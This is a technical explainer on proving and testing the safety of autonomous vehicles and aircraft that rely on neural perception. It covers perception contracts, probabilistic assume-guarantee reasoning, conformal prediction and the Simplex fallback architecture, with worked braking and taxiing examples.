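When the chosen signals include both the true and the estimated positions, Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the result is the weakest possible assumption, meaning that a perception component satisfies it exactly when the whole system is safe. Because the true position is usually unknown during operation, they also compute an assumption that mentions only the estimates. This second assumption is stricter in general, and for some systems it doesn't exist.

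For the simplest model, the version with estimates alone has 7 states. It groups the nine estimates by command, three to each, because the aircraft responds only to the command. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, but TaxiNet places it in the left zone. The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft into the right zone, pointing right. Only a left turn is safe now, so the next estimate can be wrong but must be one of the three that produce a left turn: "centre, pointing right", "right, straight" or "right, pointing right". Any of the other six would lead the aircraft off the taxiway or past 35 degrees.

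The assumption stays much smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft. When the number of zones across the taxiway rises from 3 to 101, the model grows from 99 states to 92,709. With 101 zones, the assumption has 301 states, and a laptop computed it in about 82 seconds.

The assumption is small because it has only one state for each of the 7 combinations of zone and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model. The aircraft starts from a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way, so anyone who knows the estimates can work out the commands and, from those, the true position. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind or a slippery patch could move the aircraft to a zone that the assumption does not cover. The algorithm can handle a model with several possible responses to a command, but it would then have to merge more states and would allow fewer estimates.

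Engineers can also extract a separate condition for each true position. For example, if the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and points between 11.7 and 35 degrees to the right, the estimate must belong to one of the three groups of values listed above. This condition is less demanding than the usual test, which requires the estimate to match the true position, and engineers can apply it to single labelled images instead of sequences. The project's industrial partner uses these conditions to help write requirements for the network.

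The 2018 proposal by Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu started with the network instead. Its procedure groups inputs that have the same known label, then tries to prove local robustness in the region around each group. The proved regions, 177 of them for ACAS Xu, become the network's contract. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the earlier one left open how to relate such contracts precisely to the safety of the whole system.

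Starting from the system solves that problem and needs no training data. Because the analysis allows the network any output, it also covers every kind of camera and weather. But the network must still satisfy the resulting assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet does, for much the same reasons as with the distance estimator. They calculate that the probability of TaxiNet violating the assumption approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing.

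### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption does not depend on how good the network is, whereas a perception contract takes a particular network's errors into account. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh et al., 2023) defines such a contract using an invariant, a condition on the system's state that is true at the start and remains true after every step.

For the braking car, let s(v) = 2 + 0.2v + v²/16 be the distance needed at speed v. A suitable invariant is "the controller has commanded full braking, or the obstacle is at least s(v) metres away". While this holds, the car can still stop in time.

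An estimate preserves the invariant in a given state if the controller, acting on the estimate instead of the true value, takes the system only to states in which the invariant still holds. Suppose the camera again takes 20 pictures per second, so a car at 20 metres per second covers 1 metre between pictures. If the obstacle is at least 32 metres away, every estimate preserves the invariant, because the distance will still be at least 31 metres at the next picture. If the obstacle is closer than that, only an estimate of 34 metres or less preserves it. At 15 metres per second, the controller doesn't need such an estimate until the obstacle is 19.8 metres away.

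A perception contract is a condition on pairs of true and estimated values. Every pair that meets it must preserve the invariant in every state that has those true values. Astorga and colleagues prove that the whole system is safe on three premises:

- The invariant holds and ensures safety when the controller receives perfect information in a model of the environment.
- The model covers everything the real environment can do.
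- The camera and network meet the contract in every state that the real system reaches.

The proof proceeds one step at a time. If the invariant holds at the current step and the estimate meets the contract, the controller's action ensures that the invariant holds at the next step.

To find a contract, Astorga and colleagues run the network on images with known true values and collect pairs of true and estimated values. A learning program then proposes a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, that accepts all these pairs. A verifier looks for a pair that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, it returns the pair as a counterexample and the learning program tries again. One test, for example, is whether the true and estimated heading angles add up to less than 0.132. The researchers doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, even after looking at thousands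 of images.

The researchers tested the method on an electric vehicle that tracks its lane and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. Their first invariant for lane keeping required the vehicle to get closer to the centre line at every step. No realistic network could satisfy that, because a tiny error near the line can place the vehicle on the wrong side of it. They then applied the condition only when the vehicle was some distance from the line, and found a contract. They report that the contracts, fitted to one set of images, also described safe perception well on images recorded while the vehicles were driving themselves.

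### Proved safety and tested conformance

Astorga and colleagues use the contract to prove that the system is safe, but they only test whether the network meets the contract. The distance estimator's specification therefore still has a gap, now in the third premise, which concerns every image the camera will take. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Sayan Mitra, one of the paper's four authors, said the team had shown that it is possible to prove numerically that a network's uncertainty stays within certain bounds. The paper claims less, stating that nobody can formally prove that the network meets its contract, because there is no formal account of which images correspond to which true values.

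They answer that the contract gives testers something precise to check. They propose testing the network on images from the field and on synthetic images of rare situations, and monitoring vehicles on test tracks where other sensors measure the true position. Checking the contract is more informative than watching whether the vehicle crashes. On a dry road, a car may stop in time despite a large error that would cause a collision on a wet one. If the model of the environment includes wet roads, the contract forbids that error, so a test on the dry road exposes it.

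That is an advantage, and it lets engineers test the network on single images without driving the car. It doesn't answer the objection, and the researchers don't claim it does. In an earlier paper on the same approach, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues expected full formal verification of perception to remain difficult for the foreseeable future. How far tests can replace a proof depends on how well the network conforms to its contract in practice, and a study of automatic landing gives figures for this.

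### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, simulated an aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The researchers varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

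Their contract M gives, for each true state x, a ball of acceptable estimates M(x). It has to satisfy two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and lighting condition considered, the actual estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system is safe if the controller receives arbitrary estimates from M(x).

The conditions pull in opposite directions. Larger balls make conformance easier and correctness harder.

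To fit the contract, Li and colleagues sampled states and lighting conditions and ran the perception system on each. They used ordinary regression to fit the centre of each ball as a function of the true state. For the radius, they used quantile regression, which estimates a value that a chosen share of the data falls below. An algorithm then computes every state the aircraft could reach if the estimates stayed within the contract. If some of these states lie outside the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller sets, discards lighting conditions in which perception performs badly, and fits a new contract. It stops when the contract ensures safety or when it has found conditions in which the landing fails.

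The researchers aimed for a conformance of 90%. Let p be the true share of estimates that lie within the contract, and p̂ the share in n samples. For a given contract, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

They needed about 34,500 samples to keep the difference within 1 percentage point with δ = 0.1%. They used 40,000, and 92.4% of the estimates were within the contract. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. With so many samples the error is probably small, but a separate test set would have avoided it.

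The lighting conditions that remained after 12 rounds of refinement were not obvious. Perception was poor in most very dim or very bright light. It also failed in nearly normal light when the sun was at a certain angle, because glare hid the runway points, so an engineer who assumed "normal daylight" would have included conditions where perception failed. With the sun at the same angle but less ambient light, perception worked.

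In 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions, the aircraft always stayed inside the boxes. Under the rejected conditions, it left them in 8 out of 10 landings. This is good evidence that the method separates easy conditions from hard ones, but the proof does not explain the 30 successes, because it assumes that every estimate in a landing lies within the contract. About 1.4% of the roughly 30,000 estimates fell outside it, an average of around 14 per landing. In one landing the aircraft also left the set of states that the algorithm had computed, though it stayed inside the boxes. The landings were safe because the system tolerated violations that the proof excludes. Even if one landing in twenty failed, 30 successes in a row would still occur about 21% of the time.

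A second study, of a drone flying through gates in a simulated laboratory, aimed for only 70% conformance because the drone's perception system was highly sensitive to its surroundings. All 20 test flights under the accepted conditions were safe, while 19 of the 20 under other conditions were unsafe.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their figures apply only if the system in use meets the same distribution of situations they sampled. For these landings they varied two properties of light, and they had done a similar analysis for fog and rain. The contract doesn't cover any condition that nobody thought to vary, just as the distance estimator's contract didn't cover low sun. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the invariant with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as the system approaches its target. This lets engineers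 look for the conditions in which the aircraft also converges to its intended path, but the contract still comes from data.

### From the estimate back to the truth

A car on the road knows the estimate but not the true distance, so it cannot check a perception contract directly. An inverse perception contract works in the other direction. For a given estimate y, it returns the true states that could have produced it:

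M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}.

If the estimator is always within 3 metres of the truth and reports 36 metres, the obstacle is between 33 and 39 metres away. A cautious controller can assume the most dangerous of these distances, 33 metres. At 20 metres per second, a controller with perfect information would brake at 31 metres, so a controller that subtracts 3 metres from every report brakes when the report reaches 34 metres, the carmaker's original threshold. The inverse contract generalises this fixed 3-metre allowance to errors that vary with the situation.

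Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned such a contract from data for a small drone's vision system. Their set contains the true value with high probability, but not always. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, used the same idea to correct the perception of a simulated car following another vehicle along a lane. They trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random so that repeated runs give a range of answers, on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. For each new estimate, the network produces a set of possible true states, and the controller acts on the riskiest one.

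The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect information, the car was safe in all of them. With the actual perception system, it was safe only in the 9 scenarios with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased the time to complete them by 2.8% on average.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system is safe if the set always contains the true state and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition suits braking, because braking that avoids a near obstacle also avoids a distant one. It is doubtful for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane has to steer right, and the same command could take a car near the right edge out of the lane.

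The first condition fails more visibly. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The researchers examined the logs of the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe and attributed every failure to sets that missed the true state. They add that any method of learning the contract from data would face the same problem. The controller also made a difference. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller and three with another, while the third kept the car safe in every scenario. Since the perception system, the roads and the weather were the same for all three, the choice of controller must have affected either how often the set missed the true state or how much harm a miss did.

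## Combining probabilistic evidence about components

Tests of a learned component rarely support a claim about every situation. In the landing study, for example, 92.4% of the position estimates lay within the perception contract. The contract algebra can't use this figure, because it only covers whether a component satisfies a contract or doesn't. To draw conclusions about the whole system from test results, engineers need contracts that include probabilities, as well as rules for combining them.

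### Probability and confidence

Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, put probabilities inside the assumptions and guarantees. The basic statement in their logic is that a condition holds at a given moment with at least a given probability. For the distance estimator, such a guarantee could be

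P(reported distance − true distance ≤ 3 m) ≥ 0.999.

The guarantee as a whole is still either true or false, so refinement works as before. If the estimator's error follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the guarantee is equivalent to m + 3.09σ ≤ 3, because a normal variable lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean once in a thousand times. Many kinds of noise have no such formula, so the researchers use conservative approximations that optimisation software can handle. They applied the method to controllers for an aircraft's power system, among other examples. The method requires a mathematical model of the noise, which engineers don't have for a neural network's errors on wet asphalt.

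A probabilistic contract leaves the assumption A and the guarantee G free of probabilities. It adds a distribution of situations and a number p, and claims that a history drawn from that distribution satisfies the contract with probability at least p:

P(if A holds, then G holds) ≥ p.

Histories in which the assumption fails count as successes here. If the contract assumes daylight and 40% of drives are at night, an estimator that is always wrong still satisfies the contract with probability 40%. Engineers can avoid this by testing only situations in which the assumption holds.

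Engineers can't know the exact probability that a drive will satisfy the contract, but they can use tests to calculate a lower bound. If 1,000 simulated drives all satisfy the contract, the probability is at least 0.05^(1/1000), or 99.70%, with 95% confidence, and at least 0.001^(1/1000), or 99.31%, with 99.9% confidence. The confidence level describes how often the test procedure gives a correct bound. If many teams each ran 1,000 drives and calculated a bound at 99.9% confidence, on average at least 99.9% of the teams would get a correct one.

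### Rules for tests, proofs and combinations

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that combines tests, proofs and assumptions into a bound for a whole system. Engineers describe the distribution of scenes, including details such as the weather and the width of the car in front, in a programming language called Scenic, and a simulator plays out each scene. The tool assigns a probability and a confidence to each piece of evidence, and derives a new probability and confidence whenever it combines contracts.

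| Evidence or step | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| k successes in n tests | Clopper-Pearson lower bound | c, chosen beforehand |
| A proof that the proof checker accepts | 1 | 1 |
| An assumption | Stated by the user | Stated by the user |
| Replacing a contract by one that it refines | p1 | c1 |
| Composition or conjunction | p1 + p2 − 1 | c1 · c2 |
| Weak merge | p1 · P(A1) + p2 · (1 − P(A1)) | c1 · c2 |

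The Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of p for which

P(at least k successes in n tests) = 1 − c

if each test succeeds with probability p. At any lower p, a result as good as the observed one would be even less likely. With 10 failures in 1,000 tests and 99.9% confidence, the bound is about 97.6%, although 99% of the tests succeeded.

The composition rule adds the bounds on each component's probability of failure. If one contract fails with probability at most 1 − p1 and another with probability at most 1 − p2, then at least one of them fails with probability at most (1 − p1) + (1 − p2). Suppose the braking controller is proved to meet its contract, the estimator's contract holds with probability 99%, and the brakes' contract holds with probability 99.5%. The whole car then meets its requirement with probability at least 98.5%, even if the estimator and the brakes tend to fail on the same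 drives. The rule becomes useless for systems with many components, since a hundred components at 99% each give a lower bound of zero.

Vin and colleagues assume that all pieces of evidence are independent, so they can multiply confidences. Independence here means that one test campaign's chance of producing a false bound doesn't depend on whether another campaign produced one. The assumption matters little in this case, because adding up the chances of a false bound doesn't require independence and gives almost the same result. Two results at 99.9% confidence give 99.8001% by multiplication and 99.8% by addition.

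Weak merge, which is new in their work, divides the situations between two contracts. The merged contract applies if either assumption holds, and then promises at least one of the two guarantees. In the formula, p1 is the probability of success within A1, and p2 is the probability outside it. If engineers have a proof for A1, p1 is 1 and they can run all their simulations on the other situations. The tool draws scenes at random and counts those in A1 as successes without simulating them. This saves time only when the starting scene determines whether A1 holds, as it does when A1 concerns the weather or the width of a car.

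### The braking and drone studies

The simulated car in the braking study must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It estimates the distance as the median of readings from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The radar's manufacturer is assumed to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 metres for cars at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser sensor's manufacturer is assumed to guarantee the same in clear weather. When both guarantees apply, the median is also within 0.1 metres of the true distance, whatever the camera reports. If the median were more than 0.1 metres too low, at least two of the readings would be too, but only the camera's error can exceed 0.1 metres. The same argument applies if the median is too high.

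Both conditions held in 35% of the scenes. Vin and colleagues proved the perception contract for those scenes and tested it in the others. In the second study, a drone flies along a wall in wind using satellite positioning and a camera-based estimator, and the proof covered 53% of the scenes. Each analysis had eight hours of simulation, and the table leaves out scenes that the tool rejected.

| | Simulated | Failed | Counted as proved | Bound for the whole system |
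|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, testing alone | 3,594 | 220 | 0 | 91.55% |
| Braking, proof and testing | 3,643 | 197 | 1,876 | 94.59% |
| Drone, testing alone | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, proof and testing | 1,738 | 0 | 1,980 | 99.81% |

The confidence is 99.8% for the braking results and 99.9% for the drone's. If there are no failures in n scenes, the lower bound on the drone's probability of success is 0.001^(1/n). The proof raises n from 1,752 to 3,718, which roughly halves the upper bound on the probability of failure.

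The improvement in the braking study is harder to explain. The baseline's published record shows that Vin and colleagues tested perception alone, obtained a bound of 92.55%, and combined it with an assumed 99% for the brakes, although they describe the baseline as testing the system as a whole. In those tests, 93.88% of the drives satisfied the perception contract. Even unlimited testing at that rate would have raised the perception bound only to that figure, yet the combined analysis reached 95.59%.

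The results of the two runs are also inconsistent. If the sensors had always met their guarantees, and the other scenes had failed at the 5.4% rate from the combined analysis, about 3.6% of the baseline tests should have failed. In fact 6.1% failed, and the gap is too large to be chance. Perhaps the simulated sensors sometimes broke the guarantees that the proof assumes, or the runs differed in some other way. The drone study is therefore better evidence for the method.

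The braking study used simulated sensors and no neural network. Each sensor reports the true distance plus an artificial error, which for the camera is only a small amount of normally distributed noise. When they fail, the radar overestimates the distance and the laser sensor underestimates it. If both fail at once, the camera's reading therefore usually lies between theirs and becomes the median. On a real road, spray might make two sensors err in the same direction. Vin and colleagues state that their results are sound for the simulated system and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

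### When two sensors are better than one

Seshia and colleagues asked whether using a camera model and a laser model together makes a car more reliable. The answer depends on how often both are wrong at the same time. Suppose each is right in 99% of situations. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of situations, so at least one is right in 99.99%. If they always fail together, at least one is right in only 99%. Engineers who know only the two separate accuracies can't guarantee more than 99%.

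When each model is wrong with probability q and the correlation between their errors is φ,

P(both wrong) = q² + φ · q · (1 − q).

For q = 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the probability that both are wrong from 0.01% to 0.11%, eleven times as much.

Correlations between the errors of learned models can be far higher. When Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, each network was wrong on about 30% of the photographs. Their counts imply that both were wrong on 23.85%, compared with 9.2% if the errors had been independent, which gives a correlation of about 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.65 for ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. If the errors of two obstacle detectors with 1% error rates were this correlated, at least one detector would be right about 99.3% of the time.

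The errors of a camera model and a laser model are probably less correlated than the errors of those networks, which were given the same photographs. They are still unlikely to be independent, because heavy rain can degrade both sensors and an unusual vehicle may be missing from both sets of training data. Engineers therefore have to measure joint failures on recordings from both sensors at once, which takes many more tests. To show with 99.9% confidence that one model is wrong at most 1% of the time, they need 688 tests without a failure. To show that both are wrong at most 0.01% of the time, they need about 69,000 joint tests without a joint failure. Assuming independence is tempting because it would avoid nearly all of this work.

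The car also needs a way to benefit when only one model is right. It can brake if either model reports an obstacle, but then it also brakes for both models' false alarms. If each model raises a false alarm in 1% of situations, the car may brake unnecessarily in up to 2%.

Suppose the camera model's contract says it is right in daylight, and the laser model's contract says it is right when there is no rain or snow. If both contracts hold, at least one model is right except on a night with rain or snow. If 30% of drives take place at night and 10% in rain or snow, the uncovered share could be anything from 0 to 10%, depending on how often darkness and bad weather coincide. A second model makes the car more reliable if it is right in situations where the first is wrong and the controller can act on a single correct report. Engineers should concentrate their joint tests on the situations that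 neither contract covers.

### From one image to a whole drive

The camera in the braking example takes 20 pictures per second, or 600 in half a minute. If the estimator is right on 99.9% of the images and its errors are independent, the probability that it makes no error in those 600 images is

0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Requiring a condition to hold with probability 99.9% at every moment is therefore much weaker than requiring a 99.9% probability that it holds for the whole drive. Li and Nuzzo's logic expresses the weaker kind of requirement.

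Real errors tend to persist because consecutive images are nearly identical. Suppose the estimator is still wrong on 0.1% of images, but after an error on one image it has a 98% chance of being wrong on the next. Errors then last 50 images on average, and about 98.7% of the half-minute drives contain none, up from 55%, but the errors that remain are much more dangerous. At 20 metres per second, an overestimate in a single image may delay braking by one metre, but one that lasts for 50 images may delay it by 50 metres, which is more than the distance the car needs to stop.

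Persistent errors also defeat a common remedy, which is to ignore any reading that disagrees with those before and after it. The chance that three given consecutive images are all wrong is one in a billion with independent errors, but about one in a thousand in the persistent example. Average accuracy per image is the same in both, so engineers can't use it to determine which kind of estimator they have.

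ScenicProver tests complete simulated drives, which avoids having to combine results from individual images. A drive counts as a success only if the guarantee holds throughout. The resulting bound applies to drives of the simulated length, and a bound for longer drives requires new tests or a further argument.

### When the car's actions change its inputs

In a closed loop, the estimator's errors also affect which images it receives next. Suppose engineers test the estimator on recordings of a careful driver who always brakes early. The recordings contain few images of a nearby obstacle taken at high speed. If the estimator overestimates the distance, the car brakes late and ends up in those situations, where the error may be even larger.

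The effect can grow quickly. Suppose each image has a 0.1% chance of an error that takes the car outside the tested conditions. Out of 600 images, an average of 0.6 would be outside those conditions if the car returned after one image, and 149 if it never returned.

Vin and colleagues argue that engineers who analyse a system by components need to retest only the components that have changed. This is correct for proofs that cover every possible history, but not for test results, which depend on the distribution of histories that the whole system produces. When engineers change the braking controller, the car approaches obstacles differently and the camera takes different pictures, so the old tests of the estimator don't describe the new distribution. The composition rule also requires both probabilities to refer to the same distribution, so engineers can't use it to combine a bound for the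 brakes from a dry test track with one for the estimator from rainy city streets.

### TaxiNet's average case

One way to reduce this dependence is to measure errors separately for each true state and use the model of the loop to calculate how often each state occurs. Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* does this for TaxiNet, the taxiing aircraft's perception network. Unlike the worst-case analysis, this average-case analysis uses the network's measured performance on 11,108 images, where its mean error was about 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading.

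A confusion matrix records how often TaxiNet reported each possible zone of position and heading for each true zone, and the analysis uses these frequencies as probabilities. The model draws an estimate at random using the probabilities for the aircraft's true state, the controller responds to the estimate, and the aircraft moves to a new state. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The size of the model depends on the number of zones, not on the number of parameters in the network.

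A smaller example shows why the loop matters. Suppose that on each step, an aircraft in the centre of the taxiway has a 5% chance of receiving a wrong estimate, which moves it to the edge. At the edge, it has a 10% chance of receiving a wrong estimate and leaving the taxiway; otherwise it returns to the centre. Each estimate is at least 90% likely to be right, but the aircraft has about a 38% chance of leaving the taxiway within 100 steps.

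Pasareanu also analyses a version with a check on the network's internal activity, which 82.1% of the images pass. The confusion matrices for this version include only those images. If the check fails repeatedly, the system stops or hands control to the pilot. According to the slides, the check improved safety.

Because the model draws each estimate afresh, it treats errors in successive images as independent once the true state is known. A skid mark that causes errors for five seconds would violate that assumption. The proportions in the confusion matrix are estimated from finitely many images, so a further analysis calculates confidence intervals for the final probability. These intervals don't help if the images don't represent the taxiways where the aircraft will be used. Pasareanu responds that the system should be safe at least in the average case.

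### Intervals and a new environment

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives each estimate a range of probabilities instead of a single one. For example, if an estimate occurred 20 times in 200 images of the same state, its true probability could reasonably lie between about 6% and 15%. A model checker looks for the combination of probabilities within these ranges that makes the system least safe.

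To find out whether the result still applies in a new environment, they collect data there. For each state, they first treat all possible sets of probabilities as equally plausible, then update this belief with the new counts. Next, they calculate how much of the updated belief lies within the old ranges. The intended conclusion is that, with a certain confidence, the new environment fits the model, and that if it does, the system is safe with at least a certain probability.

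The researchers tested the method on a simulated vehicle heading for a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. In the original environment, the guaranteed success rate under the model was only 58%, though all 1,000 runs in each of four test sets succeeded. In a separate trial, halving the width of the grid squares from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed rate from 3.6% to 99.98%, with no change to the vehicle. For a second system, a car that has to climb a hill and estimates its position from images, they report a guarantee of 99.91% for two starting points, both well up the hill and near top speed.

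The check on new environments separated familiar from unfamiliar ones perfectly, with a calculated confidence of 65% to 78% for four data sets from the original environment and zero for ten altered ones. But the altered environments were extreme, with success rates between 2.5% and 50.5%, and Peper and colleagues left out milder changes because they couldn't be sure whether these lay outside the model. The reported confidence is also the median over all states. The safety proof requires the new environment to fit the ranges in every state, and the probability of that is at most the lowest confidence for any single state.

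### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches an error margin to a learned component's output without a model of the network or of the noise. Engineers can apply it to the distance estimator as follows:

1. Collect n new images with known distances, which they did not use for training.
2. Calculate the size of the estimator's error on each image, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
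3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Use the k-th smallest error as the margin around every future estimate.

With 999 images and α = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 3 metres, the true distance for a new image lies within 3 metres of the estimate with probability at least 99%.

This works if the 999 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties), so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. The guarantee is an average over all situations, so the margin might cover 99.9% of daytime images but only 95% of night-time ones.

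Images from a single drive are not exchangeable, because neighbouring images resemble one another. Engineers can instead treat each drive as one data point. They record, say, 999 drives with the finished car, take the largest error from each, and sort these errors. The margin they set from this list covers every image of a new drive with probability at least 99%, so they do not need to multiply over 600 images.

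Changes to the controller are harder to handle. If the new margin is 5 metres instead of 3, the engineers will make the car brake earlier, so its drives will differ from those used to calculate the margin. They can hold the new controller fixed and calibrate again, but the margin may change again too. Alternatively, they can allow for a limited change in the drives. If no event's probability differs by more than δ between the old drives and the new ones, the margin still covers a new drive with probability at least 1 − α − δ. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 94%. To choose a trustworthy δ, the engineers need to know how the controller affects the drives.

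Another repair adjusts the margin while the car is in use. Whenever the true distance becomes known, the car widens the margin by η(1 − α) if the error exceeded it and narrows it by ηα if not, where η sets the speed of adjustment. As long as the errors are bounded, the share of misses approaches α in the long run, even if the inputs shift. But this guarantee covers only the average, so all the misses could still occur in the few seconds before emergency braking, when the estimate matters most.

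### Contracts for separately trained skills

A stricter way to handle the shift is to require each component to succeed from every state in which it may have to start. Klukas and Neary (2026) do this in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* for teams trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In their main example, a chess king, knight and rook in a maze must press coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne.

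The method divides the team's task into small subtasks such as "press the blue plate". Each subtask's contract specifies a time limit, a required probability of success, how the subtask fits into the team's plan, and which subtask may follow. A learned behaviour satisfies the contract if it reaches the subtask's goal within the time limit with at least the required probability, from every state in which the previous subtask can end.

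If each subtask's success probability holds from every starting state its contract covers, the probabilities can be multiplied without assuming independence. However the earlier subtasks succeeded, the next one starts from a state that its contract covers. Six subtasks that each succeed at least 97% of the time will therefore succeed in sequence with probability at least 0.97⁶, or about 83%. A contract based on the average starting state would not support this calculation, because an earlier subtask might systematically leave later ones in difficult states.

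The contracts don't specify which piece must satisfy them, so the training program can reassign subtasks. In the maze, it first chose a route on which the king had to press a yellow plate. After about 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded at this only 1% of the time, and the program switched to another route. It later reassigned two subtasks on the new route to the knight, whose measured success rate was at least 99% on both, compared with zero for the previous piece. The finished team completed the maze in the one recorded demonstration. On three other cooperative tasks, with five training runs each, all final tests succeeded. In short timing trials, comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train, but they also used a different learning algorithm, so the contracts may not explain the difference.

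Klukas and Neary point out that their measured success rates are not certified bounds for the worst starting state. Each rate comes from 128 trials with randomly chosen starting states. Even 128 successes in 128 trials would show, with 99.9% confidence, only that the average success rate is at least 94.7%, below the 97% to 100% that the maze contracts required.

The composition also requires that only one subtask runs at a time, that waiting pieces never interfere with the active one, and that someone supplies the plan and a reliable way to recognise when a subtask is complete. In a grid world, a program can look up whether the knight is on the blue plate. A car would need a perception component to recognise when a subtask is complete on a road, and that component would need its own contract.

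## Safe fallbacks and limits fixed at design time

Test results for a learned component apply only to situations like those in the tests. To get guarantees that hold whatever the component outputs, engineers can add a simple, verifiable controller that takes over while it can still keep the system safe. The safety proof then holds however badly the learned component behaves, even if it changes with every update.

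### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha published this idea in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), his doctoral student, describes Sha's Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two sorting programs. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to verify, while a faster program is too complicated to verify. A small verified program lets the faster one rearrange the items in a list but not change, add or remove any, then checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong or the faster program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person replaces the faster program and sorts by hand.

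A command to a car or an aircraft is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say which command is correct. Sha's solution accepts a command of unknown quality as long as a verified controller could still recover from the resulting state. A Simplex system therefore has an unverified controller, a verified fallback, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

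Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex software that Boeing developed for this aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary one can fly it stably.

Besides a good fallback, Sha adds, the proof requires showing that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller and that the simple controller always runs on time.

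### The switching rule

The recoverable set R contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R,

where β(s) is the fallback's command in state s and f gives the state one step later. For the braking car, R consists of the states in which the obstacle is at least s(v) = 2 + 0.2v + v²/16 metres away, the distance the car needs to stop with a 2-metre gap.

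The decision module checks the state only at intervals of length Δ. In between, the learned controller may do anything the car is physically capable of, so it isn't enough for the car to be in R at the moment of the check. The rule has to be

keep the learned controller only if Reach(s, Δ) ⊆ R,

where Reach(s, Δ) contains every state that the system can reach from s within Δ under any commands. Suppose the system is in R at one check. If the condition holds, the system stays in R until the next check. If the condition fails, the fallback takes over while the system is still in R and keeps it there. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it, and the argument uses no facts about what the learned controller computes.

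Suppose the carmaker now uses a learned controller that operates both the accelerator and the brakes. The car can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, and the decision module checks the true distance and speed every 0.1 seconds. The fallback cuts the throttle at once and brakes fully. At 20 metres per second, the worst the learned controller can do before the next check is to accelerate fully towards the obstacle. The car then covers 2.0 metres, reaches 20.3 metres per second, and needs s(20.3) = 31.8 metres to stop. The fallback must therefore take over when the obstacle is 33.8 metres away.

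| Time between checks | Distance at which the fallback must take over at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Continuous checking | 31.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 33.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 45.6 m |
| 1 s | 61.2 m |

Each additional tenth of a second adds about 3 metres to the distance required. The decision module can be slightly less cautious if it receives each command before the car carries it out and the command stays fixed until the next check, because it then has to account for only that command. If the learned controller commands a steady speed of 20 metres per second, the module can allow this down to a distance of 33.0 metres.

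### Computing the recoverable set

A formula describes the recoverable set of the braking car. For most machines engineers have to compute it, and a standard method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. On a grid of states, it works roughly as follows:

1. Mark every state that counts as a failure, such as a collision.
2. For each unmarked state, check whether some command avoids the marked states at the next time step, even if gusts, slippery patches or other vehicles do the worst that the engineers' stated bounds allow.
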